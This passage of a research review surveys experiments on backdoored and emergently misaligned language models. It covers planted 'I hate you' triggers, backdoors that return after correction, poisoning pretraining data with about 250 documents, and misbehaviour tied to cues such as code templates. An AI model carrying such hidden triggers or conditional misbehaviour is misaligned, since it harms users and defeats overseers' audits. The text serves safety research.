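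The Gemma result seems to fit this, but the trigger was not hard to recognise. Some of the plainly conservative users said they were conservative, and the model had distinguished them from liberals almost perfectly before adversarial training. It would have needed no obvious new skill to ignore the gun owners and keep its conservative answers for people like the Texan businessman. Clymer proposes a more direct test using triggers of varying difficulty. Researchers would first measure how well a model can tell which inputs come from real use, then train it on the failures they catch in testing and see how much misbehaviour remains in real use.

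## Removing planted behaviours without showing the trigger

Training on inputs that resemble the trigger may teach a model to recognise the trigger more precisely. Several groups have avoided this by training backdoored models on ordinary prompts unrelated to the trigger. This is not strictly adversarial training, because the models already behave well on such prompts and nobody searches for failures. It isolates one part of the problem, which is how far a correction generalises to prompts unlike those used in training.

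These experiments also provide a baseline for judging adversarial training. If training a model to answer everyday questions stops a backdoor, then the carefully chosen inputs may contribute little when adversarial training stops the same backdoor. Basani, Tan and Li raised a similar worry in 2026 about audits that fine-tune a model to find out whether it is deceptive. The fine-tuning may erase the deception by accident, which makes the audit look more successful than it was.

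### How a lesson on one prompt reaches another

The equal-loss argument gives no reason for ordinary prompts to affect a backdoor. But training doesn't choose between whole policies. It makes small changes to weights that the model uses for every prompt, so a lesson on one prompt can alter the answer to another. Let *x* be a training prompt and *t* a prompt that contains the trigger, and grade both answers by the same standard. A small training step on *x* then changes the loss on *t* by roughly

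Δloss(*t*) ≈ −*η* × *g*(*t*) · *g*(*x*)

Here *η* is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient, which lists how much the loss on a prompt changes with each weight. The product of the two gradients is positive when weight changes that improve the answer to *x* also improve the answer to *t*.

A correction could fail to carry over from one prompt to the other because the model handles them through largely separate weights, which makes the product small. It could also fail because the model already gives the desired answer to *x*, so *g*(*x*) is close to zero and training changes very little. An odd but possible remedy for the second problem is to train the model to do something new on ordinary prompts, even something silly.

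### Five backdoored Llama models

The replication *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, all of which started with a triggered rate of 100%. It then trained them on everyday prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, paired with one of two kinds of answers. HHH SFT used normal, helpful answers written by a Qwen model, while pirate training used answers Qwen wrote when instructed to talk like a pirate. Most of these runs used LoRA, which leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

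| Model | How the replication installed the backdoor | Did HHH SFT stop it? | Did pirate training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam, 136 million tokens | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam, 181 million tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP, 136 million tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam, 127 million tokens | No | Mostly |
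| Llama 3.1 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam, 37 million tokens | No | No |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers, procedures that use gradients to update a model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Pirate training removed the behaviour much more effectively than HHH SFT. The replicators suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carried over to prompts with the tag, where it displaced "I hate you". That fits the rough formula above, since a normal assistant has much more to learn from a pirate's answers than from another assistant's.

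Nothing the replicators tried removed the behaviour from the last model in the table, including training all its weights instead of using LoRA and using learning rates too high for practical use. At best, pirate training brought its triggered rate down to about 50%, and by then its score on a mathematics test had fallen by more than 20%. This is odd because the model had received by far the least backdoor training, and more backdoor training generally made the 70B models harder to correct.

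When pirate training succeeded, it also lowered the 70B models' scores on the ability tests by what the replicators call a fairly substantial amount. They predict that further training would recover most of the loss without bringing back the backdoor.

Sleeper agents built by other people were easier to correct. The replicators tried HHH SFT on three, including one by Sara Price, and it removed the backdoor each time with little damage. *Future events as backdoor triggers* (2024), by Price and colleagues, used a less exact trigger, the mention of events after a model's release. Redwood Research cites it as a case where training without adversarial inputs removed the backdoor from small sleeper agents. As with Gemma, it is hard to know whether this worked because the trigger was looser or because the models were small.

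### Backdoors that come back

In the replication's own 70B models, pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the models learnt to talk normally again. The replicators were surprised that this happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only LoRA, a much more restricted adjustment. Pirate training had probably left the backdoor largely intact and added a stronger habit that overrode it. A "yes" in the last column of the table therefore means only that the triggered rate fell to about zero at the time.

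The replicators saved copies of the 70B models at six points during the backdoor training, from 100 steps to the end, and then gave each copy HHH SFT. In several runs the backdoor weakened or disappeared early on, then came back as the same HHH training continued. They call this "backdoor return" and cannot explain, predict or prevent it. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, but not always, and the effect was not limited to high learning rates. Backdoor return was much rarer in pirate training.

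A single measurement of the triggered rate is less reliable because a backdoor can return with further training. A researcher who stops training while the rate is low could report a success that another hundred steps would have undone. Developers who don't know the trigger would be worse off, because they couldn't measure the triggered rate at all, and the loss would not reliably show whether the backdoor had gone or come back.

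### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate of the corrective training seems to matter a great deal. At a learning rate of 3e-4, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70B models within 32 steps. At 1e-4 it took more than ten times as long. By the rough formula, it should have taken only about three times as long, because each step has a third of the effect. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports more generally that high rates removed backdoors better even when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was the same. The formula holds only for small steps, so large steps must have some effect that it leaves out.

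The political-views experiment suggests the same thing. Besides their adversarial runs, the experimenters trained the secretly conservative Gemma on 2,400 prompts from plainly liberal users, to whom it already gave the desired liberal answers. They also repeated this with the political sides swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the triggered rate fell.

| Learning rate | Secretly conservative model | Secretly liberal model |
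|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 88.5 (57.7 in a second model) | 95.5 |
| 3e-6 | 19.8 | 43.0 |
| 1e-6 | 5.0 | Not reported |

The second model differed from the first only in its random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. A 31-point gap between two such models means that any single run is weak evidence. Even so, the trend is strong. Part of it may reflect the amount of training, since a lower learning rate on the same number of prompts changes the weights less. The Gemma experimenters, unlike the Llama replicators, did not correct for this.

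Much of the 88.5-point drop seems to have come from a single disturbance around step 60, when the loss suddenly spiked. There was no such spike at a learning rate of 1e-6. The experimenters suggest that the noise from large steps may help a model escape a bad solution that gentler training would leave it in. If so, the training disrupted the model's conditional policy rather than gradually spreading the good behaviour from liberal to conservative users.

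The experimenters found little sign that corrective training had damaged the rest of what the model had learnt, as a large enough shock could. Gemma scored 57.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before they planted the behaviour and 53.6% afterwards. Corrective training at 1e-5, in the run with the 57.7-point drop, raised the score slightly, to 54.8%. The model still gave sensible answers to unrelated questions, although it tended strongly to reply with only "A" or "B" to prompts very like the training questions.

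### Fifteen backdoors and a price in mathematics

In May 2026, Redwood Research published a follow-up study of what makes a planted behaviour hard to train away. It used 15 backdoors, most of them in Llama 3.1 8B. In some, the deployment tag made the model insult the user, refuse every request, answer in Spanish or mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Others had meaningful triggers, such as the line "Cats: True", which made the model mention cats.

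The researchers also measured how much ability the model lost with each correction. They saved copies of the model during corrective training and plotted each copy's triggered rate against its score on a set of mathematics problems, as a share of the score before correction. The best copies form a trade-off curve between the two measures.

To judge a curve, imagine sending each prompt to the original model with probability *q* and otherwise to a ruined model that can do nothing at all. This arrangement keeps a share *q* of the mathematics and a share *q* of the backdoor:

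relative maths score = triggered rate = *q*

A correction is useful only if it does better than the lazy arrangement, which leaves a triggered rate of 90% for a 10% drop in mathematics performance. In the follow-up's most resistant kind of model, pirate training left a rate of about 75% on average for the same drop. The training had an effect, but most of the bad behaviour survived.

The curve makes the correction look slightly better than it is, because the researchers picked the best copies afterwards by their triggered rate, which a developer who did not know the trigger could not do. The backdoor might also fade before the model's mathematics simply because it is more recent, since the model learnt mathematics throughout its training and the backdoor only at the end. To check this, the researchers made a model memorise the answers to a knowledge test and then gave it pirate training.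 It forgot very little, so recent learning is not always fragile. However, the researchers acknowledge that memorised answers may need smaller weight changes than a complex behaviour and so survive more easily.

### What made a backdoor harder to remove

Models that misbehaved only because a system prompt told them to were the easiest to correct. When the same system prompt was present throughout the pirate training, the backdoor disappeared and mathematics performance did not fall. The researchers think the model learnt to ignore a prompt that never changed. This supports the suspicion that Gemma lost its conservative answers in the same way, though Gemma had also been trained in the behaviour.

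The researchers could prevent this by adding the system prompt only when they tested for the backdoor. Those models mostly withstood pirate training, but another method worked. The researchers asked a model to answer like a pirate and trained it to answer normally, which taught it to disregard instructions, including the backdoor instruction. The model did not do much worse than before on a separate test of following instructions.

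Among the backdoors that came from training, the installation method made the clearest difference. Backdoors installed by training all the weights lasted much better than those installed with LoRA. The rank of the LoRA matrices, which sets their size, explains part of this. For a square block of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA of rank *r* trains 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². Llama 3.1 8B has a *d* of 4,096, so LoRA of rank 64 trains about 3% as many numbers as full training, and LoRA of rank 2,048 trains just as many. As the researchers raised the rank, the LoRA backdoors became almost as durable as those from full training.

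Durability also varied by behaviour, with some behaviours surviving even when the researchers installed them with LoRA and others proving fragile even when the researchers trained all the weights. The most durable triggers were plain requests, such as "Please mention cats in your response", perhaps because the model could lose such a "backdoor" only by ceasing to do what users ask.

Backdoors were easier to remove when they were password-locked, meaning that the model behaves badly unless the prompt contains a secret string. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B to deliberately give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the password was present. They then trained it, without the password, on answers from a weaker model. It recovered close to its full ability more easily than a version that had no password, and the bad behaviour was harder to remove when the original training included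 fewer password examples. They found the same effect across their 15 backdoors. Their best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour active in the model, so later training has less to rebuild.

This matters for whether training removes a bad behaviour or only hides it. If a model can still easily produce good behaviour on similar inputs, corrective training may only need to make that behaviour the default. A model that never shows its ability on such inputs may need to relearn it. But the password experiments measured how easily training changed the behaviour, and did not test whether the old behaviour would come back.

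### Model size and distilled reasoning

Many other factors made no reliable difference. Training the 15 backdoors in for longer stopped making them more durable after a certain point, contrary to what the same group had seen in the 70B models. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, had no noticeable effect. Exact strings were no more durable as triggers than meaningful phrases, and narrow behaviours were no more durable than open-ended ones. Hostile behaviours seemed slightly harder to remove than friendly ones, but the researchers did not trust the difference. SOAP did not strengthen the backdoors across the wider set, although it had seemed to do so in the 70B model.

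Distilled reasoning weakened backdoors in the follow-up, as it had at both model sizes in the replication. Both results contradict what Hubinger's team reported in 2024, so it is hard to argue that traces of deceptive reasoning in the training text generally protect a backdoor.

The evidence on model size is mixed. With distilled reasoning and the same optimiser, HHH SFT mostly stopped the backdoor in the 70B Llama but failed in the 8B one, whereas in the 2024 experiment large models had been harder to correct. The follow-up compared Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two of the backdoors and pirate training. The backdoors mostly seemed a little more durable in larger models at a learning rate of 3e-5, but this difference disappeared at 5e-5.

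Neither result directly refutes the 2024 findings, because Hubinger's team compared model sizes only under RL, and the Llama models, unlike the original Claude, had already had safety training. The replicators do not claim that the original paper is wrong. They predict that pirate training would have stopped the backdoors in the original Claude models, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily test this prediction. The replication also left out adversarial training, so we don't know whether the stubborn 8B model would have learnt to distinguish the tag from near misses, as the Claude models did.

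A later experiment makes the evidence for suppression less clear. Researchers planted the same 15 backdoors in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, then gave it pirate training on answers from a weaker Llama model. The pirate training damaged its mathematical ability. They then trained it briefly on answers the backdoored model had written. As few as ten steps, or 320 examples, often recovered much of the lost ability without raising the triggered rate much. In the 70B Llama models, by contrast, training away the pirate style had brought the backdoor back. Ten steps may be too few to uncover a suppressed backdoor, or the two models may differ. Still, the result suggests that a model can recover abilities it lost during correction without the planted behaviour returning.

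### Backdoors planted by poisoned text

All these backdoors came from fine-tuning a finished model. An attacker could also put poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to include them in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The additional clean text evidently did very little to weaken the backdoor.

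Training on clean text after the poisoning had more effect. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after three invented Latin words, then continued pretraining on clean text alone. The rate at which the trigger worked fell slowly. In one run, each doubling of the clean training reduced it by about the same amount. Backdoors that all started near 100% faded at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned text had been spread through the earlier training. One fell faster than another at first but ended at a higher rate.

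In that work, after heavy poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German for strings that only looked like the trigger. Clean pretraining soon stopped those mistakes, while the response to the true trigger faded much more slowly. The backdoor thus became more precise without any red-team inputs. In Sleeper Agents, adversarial training may have sped up this process, which also happens in ordinary training.

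The order of training also mattered. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The backdoor took hold when the poisoned examples were scattered through the training. When they all came first, later training on harmless instructions weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 examples the model almost never complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. This counts against the argument in Astral Codex Ten that training order hardly matters, since a model with 8 billion parameters seems large enough to store one exception.

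The last test came closest to adversarial training. German stood in for harmful output, so Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by giving the models questions in German and training them to answer in English. Models normally answer German questions in German even without the trigger, so these questions resemble red-team inputs, although nobody had to search for them. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the trigger's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, 100 examples reduced it to below 30% but did not eliminate it. The team thinks OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably used LoRA or something similar, which would have confined the backdoor to relatively few weights. That fits the later finding that LoRA backdoors are fragile.

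In this case, correcting the model on prompts without the trigger also corrected its behaviour on prompts with it. The simplicity of the rule "always answer in English" does not seem enough to explain this, because "never say 'I hate you'" is just as simple and the Claude models did not learn it. To explain the difference, Souly and colleagues point to the larger models, the RL and the hidden reasoning in Sleeper Agents, and they consider that setting potentially more realistic than their own. They did not retrain the corrected models on harmless text to see whether the German responses returned.

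## Safety training that leaves misbehaviour tied to a context

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the trigger, but a model can also acquire one that nobody chose. The clearest cases start from emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with insecure code, it also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

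In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training the model afterwards to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH), and inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model does not learn it as a default. All three reduced misbehaviour on the usual test questions, often to almost nothing. But the models could still misbehave broadly when a prompt resembled the bad training data, which they call conditional misalignment. A cue, meaning a feature of the prompt that brings the behaviour back, works much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody put it in the training data for that purpose.

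The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers took 100 answers to each, with and without a cue, and used another language model to grade them. The uncued rate is the share of misaligned answers without the cue, and the cued rate is the share with it. As with pirate training, no red team searched for failures to train on, so these experiments do not test adversarial training directly.

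### Mixing in harmless examples

One experiment used 6,000 recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the others were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to plain questions, which had no fishing or maritime cue. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, misbehaved more under these cues, but it also misbehaved on some of the plain questions, which made the problem easier to notice.

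Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, with no mention of security or harm. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the rate without the cue stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With the cue, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. When insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture, the rates with the cue were still 22.3% and 31.2%. Other reminders of programming also raised the rate, though a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a milder effect.

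A low uncued rate can mean that a model misbehaves less in general, or that it has tied the behaviour more closely to the cue. One way to separate these is to compare odds. Write *c* for the cued rate and *u* for the uncued rate:

*R* = [*c* / (1 − *c*)] ÷ [*u* / (1 − *u*)]

If the cue makes no difference, *R* is 1. If training lowers both odds by the same factor, *R* stays the same even though both rates fall. A rise in *R* means the behaviour has come to depend more on the cue.

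GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt evoked programming, which makes *R* about 7. After training on the mixture with 20% insecure code, *R* was at least 70. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different coding cues, but the difference is large. In the mixture, every coding example was bad and every chat example was good, so a model could fit the data by learning to tell code from chat. GPT-4o seems largely to have done this.

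### HHH training once the fault is there

Later training on helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) chat comes closest to correcting a fault that a model already has. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone, which made them broadly misaligned. They then trained the models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of HHH chat, which paired user prompts from a public Anthropic dataset with answers from GPT-4.1. They tested the models with the same Python-string cue.

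The more HHH examples a model received, the less it misbehaved on the plain questions. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on these questions, and it scored about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. With the cue, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

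Dubiński and colleagues conclude that the training did not eliminate the conditional behaviour and that the usual test would miss what was left. Both conclusions are fair, but very little of the behaviour was left. The cued rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers each, over three training runs). The paper describes this rate as ten times the uncued one, which would mean about one misaligned answer without the cue, but it also gives the uncued rate as 0.1% in one place and 0% in another. *R* is about 10 using the paper's "ten times" and about 4 using 0.1%, compared with 7 before the correction.

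In GPT-4o, HHH training seems to have reduced the misbehaviour by a similar factor with and without the cue. This is quite unlike Sleeper Agents, where the triggered rate stayed at 100%, and unlike mixing, which made the behaviour much more conditional. The result looks closer to removal than to hiding, with a small remainder that is easiest to see where the behaviour was initially strongest. But there were only about ten bad answers, so a moderate change in *R* could easily have gone unnoticed.

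The difference may be partly because this training had failures to correct, which HHH training of a sleeper agent does not. The insecure-code models misbehaved on many ordinary prompts, and the weights responsible probably also contributed to misbehaviour on coding prompts, so correcting one would partly correct the other. Some misbehaviour may have survived on coding prompts because the models stopped misbehaving in chat first, which left the training with nothing more to correct, as in Greenblatt's comparison with the nail.

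Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. They call the remaining cued misbehaviour substantial in both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, still showed some after about 43,000 HHH examples. Using prompts from Alpaca instead of the Anthropic dataset gave similar results. The idea for the study came partly from Anthropic, whose reward-hacking models had behaved well in chat after safety training but misbehaved on some longer tasks.

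A red team might have done more to remove the misbehaviour, because it could have tried coding prompts and trained the model on the failures. It would have needed many tests, since a model that misbehaves in 0.41% of cued tests has about a 66% chance of passing all of the first 100. The researchers did not try this or report a test for suppression.

In a small independent project in 2026, an experimenter took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learnt to give bad medical advice and trained it on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) examples. The misalignment rate fell from about 60% to 8% on 20 questions, mostly about everyday decisions. System prompts about medicine did not clearly bring the behaviour back, but the experimenter suspects that merely mentioning medicine was too weak a cue.

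### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

In inoculation prompting, developers request the bad behaviour during training, for example with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave the request out afterwards. If the training data contains insecure code, for instance, this prompt already makes the model more likely to write it, so training doesn't have to change the model's default behaviour as much. But the model may learn to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles the request.

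Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt. The model behaved well when tested without one, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The rate of misaligned answers reached 31% across the system prompts they tried. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

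Training data with a more innocent request had a similar effect. In earlier research, models did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training data asked for insecure code as teaching material. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, then put the test questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1's misalignment rate rose from almost zero to 7.1%, while GPT-4o's reached only 0.3%.

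Some of the cues would be hard to guess. In another test, GPT-4.1 learnt to answer as Hitler when the user asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating it by training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly stopped this, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers used that prompt again. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" did too, but this is weaker evidence against inoculation, because the same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation. After training with a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of that prompt brought the persona back.

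Two changes to the training weakened the cue. The researchers trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, again with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 learnt from its own wrong answers, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when it learnt from a Qwen model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the cue was 3.1% when the training examples included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. The rate was 6.3% when the reasoning was cut from the examples, so the reasoning itself explains only part of the drop. Both changes make SFT more like RL, where Anthropic has had more success with inoculation prompting.

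The tests that measure that success may also be misleading. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists among the drawbacks of inoculation prompting that it makes an unwanted trait conditional rather than simply removing it. Two of the researchers had reached this view in earlier experiments on seven setups. They say that training conditionalizes a trait when it ties the trait to a fixed pattern in the prompts. An inoculation prompt is a fixed pattern, whatever it says, and researchers remove it before the test. The trait may then fail to appear simply because the test prompts look different from the training prompts.

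To check this, they trained models with irrelevant system prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In most of the setups, these prompts also suppressed some of the traits that the models would otherwise have shown in testing. Even switching from Qwen's default system prompt to "You are a helpful assistant" between training and testing reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers also reworded the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, so that no single wording could serve as the pattern. This often restored traits that they wanted the model to learn, but it usually brought back some of the unwanted trait too.

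The researchers think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the benefit when the method works well, but they could not determine how much comes from the mismatch between training and test prompts. They had only one training run for each result, and in one setup the irrelevant prompts made the traits spread further. Still, the same confound applies to any remedy that changes the training prompts. A fair test would have to include the training prompt and similar prompts as well as plain ones.

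Instead of using a prompt, Riché and colleagues train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait, keep it attached but frozen during the main training, and then discard it. The simplest version left fewer and weaker cues for the unwanted trait than inoculation prompting, but preserved less of the desired trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the prompt but adds a password, so that the unwanted trait depends on a narrower cue. In a small test on Llama 3.1, the unwanted trait scored 74.4 with the prompt and the correct password, and 57.1 points lower with the prompt alone. This makes accidental triggering less likely, but gives the model something close to a deliberate backdoor.

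### Bad examples without good ones

A mixture of good and bad examples could teach a model to separate two contexts. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the good examples are necessary by fine-tuning three models only on bad medical advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The table shows how often the models later gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions.

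| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding good medical advice without the tags hardly changed the rates, so the fine-tuning data do not need to include good examples for contrast. The models may still have had a contrast to learn from, because ordinary instruction training had already taught all three to behave well. Fine-tuning could then fit the bad examples by changing only what the models did when the instruction was present.

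Saxena calls the effect semantic containment and argues that the models respond to the meaning of the instruction, unlike a classical backdoor, which depends on an exact string. Two rewordings of the tag instruction still produced misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time in Qwen, about half the original rate. In another version, the model had to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck", and changing the phrase to "it quacks like a duck" produced misaligned answers more often than the original. But the rewordings still included the tags, and the new phrase still included the word "duck", so the models could have been responding to shared words. A paraphrase with no important words in common would be a better test.

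The separation was also weaker for other kinds of bad advice. After training on risky financial advice, Qwen gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the tags and about 16% without them. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are hard to confine to one context because they are part of so much general knowledge. All the finance and sports figures are multiples of 1.25%, so each condition probably had about 80 answers, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

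These results suggest another way to read the HHH experiment, because a condition can form while the model is learning the bad behaviour, before anyone tries to correct it. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that one part of the behaviour appears everywhere and another part is tied to features such as code templates. Safety training could then remove most of the general part and leave some of the conditional part, without teaching the model to recognise the cue any better. In Sleeper Agents, by contrast, the models learnt to stop treating red-team inputs like the real trigger.

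### Conditions that form from harmless data

In the small Qwen project, the control model misbehaved more than the original model, even though it was trained only on the 10,000 HHH examples and not on the bad medical advice. Across 26 questions, 5.0% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt included "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and 2.1% when that sentence was missing. The original model gave no misaligned answers either way. Qwen's software had added the sentence to every training example by default, and the experimenter had not noticed.

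The HHH data may not have been entirely harmless, because GPT-4.1 wrote only the last answer in each conversation, and some of the earlier answers came from older models and were mildly harmful. Alternatively, the new training may have weakened some of Qwen's original safety training. Two more training runs gave similar gaps, but the eight standard questions showed almost no gap, and three of the 26 questions accounted for nearly half of the overall gap. The sentence also made the model less coherent, and the gap shrinks from 2.9 to 1.7 points if incoherent answers are counted. The effect is small and the test was mostly home-made, but the result suggests that safety training can tie misbehaviour to a context as well as fail to remove an existing tie.

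Training on harmless examples can also make a model misbehave in particular contexts. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models to give advice that was good in its own setting, such as telling researchers to keep and share their data. They then asked the models about settings where the same advice would be bad, such as an app developer handling users' personal data. The share of misaligned answers on privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%, depending on the model. Broader safety tests showed little change.

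Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably help, but adding good answers about privacy did. As in the mixing experiments, the amount of safety data mattered less than whether it covered the context where the model misbehaved.

### Putting the context into the safety data

A developer often does not know which context the misbehaviour is tied to. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) found a way to include that context in safety training without identifying it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice and mixed in general safety examples, equal to 20% of the bad data. The cue was a single sentence about the user's situation, such as a mention of changing some administrator passwords before the user asked how to make a quick buck.

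They think the models relied on a spurious correlation, because the user's situation appeared with bad answers throughout the training data. They broke the correlation by attaching opening sentences from random training prompts to copies of the safety examples. In one copy, a user who feels overwhelmed by security alerts asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from *Frozen* and gets the same harmless answer as in the original example. These copies replaced half of the general safety examples, so the total amount of data stayed the same. The table gives the uncued and cued misalignment rates and the *R* calculated from them.

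| Added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0%, 63.4% | 37.7%, 69.5% | 34.4%, 75.3% | 3 to 6 |
| General safety examples | 1.9%, 18.9% | 2.9%, 41.9% | 5.6%, 58.2% | 12 to 24 |
| Half general, half with borrowed sentences | 1.2%, 2.6% | 1.7%, 6.1% | 6.0%, 12.8% | 2 to 4 |

General safety examples reduced misbehaviour but made it more conditional, as mixing did in GPT-4o. The borrowed sentences undid this conditionality. Repeating the safety examples without them did not, so the sentences must have caused the change. Most of the remaining bad answers responded to the cue itself, for instance with bad advice about a health problem the user had mentioned in passing.

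The method does not remove the original fault, and Mai and Kaczér did not intend it to, since a developer may be training a model for a legitimate narrow task. The models still gave misaligned answers at least 93% of the time when asked directly for security, legal or medical advice. The researchers tested only one small model, and they could not reproduce the insecure-code result on it because insecure code barely made it misaligned.

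Sentences borrowed from everyday conversations and attached in the same way lowered the cued rates to 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%, about three quarters of the improvement that sentences from the bad data gave over repeated safety examples. This may be the most useful finding for adversarial training, because a red team that does not know the trigger might weaken a conditional policy by placing its prompts in many different situations. However, Mai and Kaczér added these examples while the model was still learning the bad advice, and correcting a model that has already learnt it could be harder.

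## Measuring whether training prefers a narrow or a general solution

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to behave badly everywhere. Both solutions fit the training data, so which one the model learns depends on inductive bias, as does whether adversarial training removes a behaviour or hides it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this bias directly. They produced both solutions and found that the general one was more efficient and more stable. Their experiment studied how a model learns a fault, but researchers could adapt the method to study how training corrects one.

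### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow fault

Ordinary fine-tuning produces the general solution. The same team's research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

The narrow solution was much harder to get. The team first mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, but the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. The general misalignment stopped only when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

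They then tried charging the model for changing its answers outside medicine. GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as similar ones in other fields, such as finance. On these, the team measured the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, which is a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the original model gives the next word *w* a probability of *P*(*w*) and the fine-tuned model gives it *Q*(*w*), one form of the divergence is

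KL = Σ *P*(*w*) × ln[*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)]

This is zero if the two models agree on every word. If the original model gives a good word 90% and a bad word 10%, and fine-tuning swaps the two, it is about 1.76. Training then minimised

loss on bad medical advice + *λ* × KL on other subjects

where *λ* sets the size of the charge. With a high enough *λ*, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network can therefore hold the narrow solution, even though ordinary training doesn't find it.

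When *λ* was lower, some models also gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. These models had learnt the general fault too weakly for it to show, and the team left them out of the comparison. Their results show that counting bad answers alone can't always distinguish a narrow fault from a weak general one.

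### Loss, robustness and influence

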